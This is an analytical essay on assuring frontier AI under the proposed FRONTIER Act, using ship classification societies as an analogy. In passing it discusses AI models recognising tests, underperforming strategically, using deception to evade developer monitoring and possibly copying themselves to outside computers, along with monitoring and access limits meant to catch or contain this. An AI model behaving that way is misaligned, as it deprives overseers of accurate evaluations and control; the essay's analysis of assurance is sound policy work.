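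Small AI failures are common enough that Brundage and colleagues could test their list of risks against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. But nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe of the kind that the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent, and other industries often tightened their rules only after people died. The United States began requiring approval of new medicines after one killed more than 100 people in 1937, and raised its aviation standards after accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. Waiting for a disaster before tightening the rules on AI would be reckless, because the first one could kill many more people.

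Assurers could learn from near misses instead. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill would require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the government, including the theft of a model, the loss of control over one, and a model's use of deception outside a test to get around its developer's monitoring. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, according to a section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. An IVO with two clients would see few incidents itself, so the reports would be most useful if the government passed them on to every IVO.

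Near misses are most informative when the same cause will recur. Salt water corrodes the steel in new ships much as it did in old ones, so a rule about ballast tanks stays useful for decades. But a developer may train its next model differently, and lessons from the old model's failures may no longer apply. Reporting could still show whether a given kind of incident is becoming more common, which outsiders can't easily find out today.

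### A handful of clients

A large classification society loses little income when a typical client leaves. A job the size of the *Sundancer*'s certification would have brought the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) less than 0.1 percent of its income in 1990. The owner of a big fleet matters more, but there are many such owners.

An IVO would have very few clients. Rep. Scott Franklin, who supports the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act* listed four under an earlier draft with a lower revenue threshold: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The current text could cover a few more because it counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. A large technology company such as Meta or Microsoft would easily pass the revenue test, and would qualify if it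 had also trained a big enough model and spent enough on AI.

Suppose six developers divided their business equally among three IVOs. Each IVO would have two clients and would lose half its income from these assessments if one left. It could take on smaller clients, such as developers that need only a compliance audit, but each large client would probably still supply a big share of its income. In the earlier simple model of a certifier's incentives, that share largely determines how tempting it is to be lenient.

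Brundage and colleagues cite the scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. But Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's largest accounting firms and had thousands of other clients. A single client can evidently matter a great deal to the office or partner in charge of it, even when the firm could do without it. Having many clients therefore helps but does not guarantee an auditor's independence.

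A developer would also have few IVOs to choose from, so its threat to leave would be weaker if they were all strict. But a single lenient IVO would restore the threat and could attract most of the market.

Having only a few AI developers may make public inspection easier. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared inspection in nine industries and found that public bodies tended to do more of the inspecting where risks were severe, checks were costly and a few firms dominated. One likely reason is that a government office can't expand and shrink as quickly as a private market, which matters less when it has only a few companies to inspect. The paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical model tests, while private firms audit governance and security under public supervision. Its comparison shows how countries divide the work,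 not which division works best, but it suggests that the small number of developers is a problem mainly for assurers that depend on their fees.

### Standards that are still changing

A surveyor can compare the thickness of a ship's plate with a published limit, but an AI assurer usually has no such limit for a test result. Brundage and colleagues describe standards for outside assessment as nascent but evolving rapidly. A test's questions may have been in the model's training data, and the test may not measure the ability it is named after. Red-teaming results depend heavily on the skill of the testers, who try to make a model misbehave.

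Even a member of Fathom, the organisation that developed the idea of IVOs, writes in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner) that researchers are nowhere near the science that serious oversight needs. Fathom treats this as a reason to create IVOs, which would have to develop the missing methods.

The FRONTIER Act leaves most of the work of setting technical standards to the IVOs, since each would propose its own tests. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers it a strength of the bill that it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law, so that they can change with practice. But two IVOs could assess the same model differently, and a developer could hire the one whose tests were easier to pass. The government's minimum requirements would need to be demanding to prevent this.

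Certification may produce settled standards more than it depends on them. The founders of Lloyd's Register might never have started if they had waited for a science of ship structures. But the register nearly failed before its surveyors had consistent rules, so its early history is a poor argument for certifying first and working out the standards later.

AI assurers could avoid some of that trouble by beginning with narrow claims that a second team can check, although the bill would have them judge a model's overall risk from the start.

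### The months between surveys

A ship's hull changes little in the six months after it passes a survey, but AI models can change much faster. METR's November review of AI-driven research at Anthropic covered the models of 113 days earlier, at a time when models were improving unusually fast. Even an accurate review could therefore be out of date by the time anyone read it.

Brundage and colleagues found that, up to December 2025, most assessments of AI systems were one-off "snapshots", and that companies frequently updated their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess the risk. The companies themselves may also have trouble keeping up with the changes. Anthropic told investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

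Assurers could respond by tying their reviews to changes in the system as well as to the calendar. Shipowners already have to report damage when it happens rather than wait for the next annual survey. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for AI. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance, carry out extra reviews after a major release or incident, and use software to watch for smaller changes. A finding would lapse automatically once the assumptions behind it were no longer true.

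Someone would still have to decide which changes were big enough to require a new review. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 20 percent of the time, and each of ten updates raises that rate by a tenth of its previous level. No single update looks alarming, but after the tenth the model succeeds 52 percent of the time. Assurers could catch this by comparing each version with the last one they had fully assessed, rather than with the one just before it.

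A developer can also slow down. Anthropic has delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*. A company that can postpone training can presumably wait for an assurer to finish. But Anthropic says in its prospectus that delaying or restricting a model could hurt its competitive position, so a developer will be more willing to wait if its rivals have to wait too. Of the six conditions, this is probably the one regulation could do most to create.

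### Tests and ordinary behaviour

The thickness of a ship's corroded steel doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it. Owners can prepare for an inspection, but they can't thicken the frames of a ballast tank overnight.

A good test result is weaker evidence about an AI model than a good thickness reading is about a ship's plate, because evaluators can't assume that a model behaves in ordinary use as it does in tests. Some models can tell when they are being tested, as Apollo Research has warned. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to underperform strategically in tests, which could hide a dangerous ability. This doesn't prove that today's models usually behave worse outside tests.

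Assurers can reduce the problem by examining ordinary use directly. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 ordinary sessions. An assurer who reads 1,000 sessions at random has about a 10 percent chance of finding an example. Software that screens 50,000 sessions and detects every example has more than a 99 percent chance. If the software detects only one example in ten, the chance falls to about 39 percent.

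Records of ordinary use can't show how a model would act in a situation that has never come up, such as a first chance to copy itself to an outside computer. Researchers are also studying models' inner workings, which might eventually reveal such tendencies before the situation arises. For now, this condition is the hardest for frontier AI to meet.

### A ship that can tell when a surveyor is aboard

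The owner of a ship that resembled a frontier AI system would rebuild it every three months, and its control system could tell when a surveyor was aboard. All its watertight doors would close properly during a survey, but some would occasionally stay open at sea. Nobody would have designed the ship to do this, and its builders couldn't fully explain it. Some of shipping's safeguards would still work on such a ship.

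| Safeguard | Effect on this ship |
|---|---|
| Approval of the plans | Could stop an obviously bad rebuild, but the plans would not show how the doors behave at sea |
| Annual survey | Would cover one of the year's four versions, with its doors closed |
| Condition of class | Would work for defects that someone had found, though the next rebuild might bring them back |
| Sharing of records when the owner changes societies | Would become more valuable, because an earlier society might have evidence of an open door |
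| Port-state detention | Officers could still hold the ship, but would see closed doors when they boarded |
| Independent choice and payment of the surveyor | Would make an honest report more likely |
| Limits on cargo and routes | Would reduce the harm even if nobody ever discovered the fault |

Safeguards that act on people mostly still work, because owners and surveyors still respond to money and penalties, but those that depend on a surveyor seeing the defect mostly fail. Even an honest, well-paid surveyor whom the owner could not dismiss would report that every door had closed. Independence is therefore not enough for credible assurance here, because the surveyor would probably certify an unsafe ship.

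The society could instead require a continuous recorder on every door. If the control system responded to the recorder as it does to a surveyor, the doors would stay closed all the time, as the society wanted. If it didn't, the recorder would reveal the fault. Either result would be useful, provided that nobody could tamper with the recorders. Monitoring an AI model would be harder, because a model can do harm in far more ways than a door can.

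The society could also restrict the ship to sheltered water with a small cargo until it had a long record of safe voyages. The equivalent for AI would be to limit what a new model can reach, such as outside networks or dangerous laboratory instructions, and to relax the limits gradually. An assurer could check those limits more easily than it could predict how the model would behave without them.

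### Classification societies and software

Ships with some of these features already exist. An ABS executive quoted in *Who Rules the Future?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) says ABS was the first society to offer special notations, which are additions to the class certificate, for autonomous and remotely controlled ships. ABS has classed an unmanned ocean-going platform built by Saildrone. The Korean Register is working with a Singapore government agency on ways to check AI-based observation systems for unmanned vessels, and the Indian Register says assessments of autonomous vessels now have to cover software, data and communications.

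Some ship classification societies now assess systems that behave less predictably than the ones their rules were written for. Fuhrmann notes that class rules were developed for predictable machinery, whereas AI-driven decisions are probabilistic. ABS tests a vessel's control systems and decision-making algorithms in simulation before the vessel goes to sea, and Lloyd's Register combines simulation with live trials. These practices count against the view that owner-paid certifiers can assess only objects that change slowly and predictably.

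Assessing an autonomous ship is a much narrower task than assessing a frontier model. The ship has to navigate, avoid collisions and cope with equipment failures, and its owner can specify the waters and weather in which it will operate. A single general-purpose model might write software, advise a chemist and control other computers. Classification societies also have a commercial interest in presenting themselves as ready to assess autonomous ships. Even so, Lloyd's Register told Naftika Chronika in 2026 that the main barrier to large-scale autonomous shipping was assurance and regulation, not the technology. The International Maritime Organization's planned code for such ships sets general goals and leaves open how an owner should show that a vessel is safe.

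The chairman of the Korean Register says its role is changing from technical gatekeeper to "proactive technical partner". A partner learns more about an unfamiliar system than an inspector who arrives at the end. But it may also find it harder to reject a design it helped develop, and an AI assurer that had spent months helping a developer improve its models might have the same difficulty.

The National Academies report is the best evidence that other industries can borrow from ship classification. Besides the failure database, it recommends that offshore drilling adopt the life-cycle approach for critical equipment such as blowout preventers, which seal a well in an emergency. Under this approach, the same body reviews the design, attends construction and inspects the equipment throughout its working life. AI assurers could similarly follow a model from training to retirement, and would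 learn more than they do from testing it shortly before release.

The report is less convincing on payment. It states, without evidence, that classification societies have no conflict of interest with the builders, operators and insurers they serve, although it also explains that the societies live on fees for their services. The rating-agency and Gujarat studies make this claim hard to accept. A blowout preventer is also closer to a ship than to an AI model, since it is a physical device that does one job. The report therefore gives more support for copying the societies' methods than for copying how they are paid.

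### Does an auditor need a builder's skill?

Some people doubt that outsiders can assess frontier models, because auditing one may take the skill needed to build one. If so, most qualified auditors will have worked for a developer or will soon have an offer from one. Kahn reports that few people have the necessary mix of technical and governance knowledge, and that the companies they would audit often hire them away with lucrative offers.

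The claim is partly right. To show that a safeguard is inadequate, an assurer only needs to find one reliable way around it, which doesn't require knowing how to train a model. It is harder to conclude that no serious flaw remains, because the assurer has to know what could have gone wrong in training and where to look for it. An assurer with less skill than the developer can therefore have good grounds for refusing a certificate, but its approvals will be less reliable.

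No one person needs to have all the skills. Brundage told Kahn that he imagines "dream teams" drawn from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. Ship surveyors also rely on specialists to measure the steel. But a team still needs some members who understand how developers train frontier models, and those are the people developers most want to hire.

Money would help. Brundage's institute, which studies auditing but does not conduct audits, is seeking $13 million to support 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. At the institute's rate, 200 employees would cost about $93 million a year. A 1 percent levy on AI spending could raise that amount from three very large developers.

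Developers could still outbid a public office or a nonprofit for the people they most wanted to hire. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These would make it harder for a developer to reward a friendly auditor with a job, but they would also keep some of the few qualified people out of auditing when assurers need to grow.
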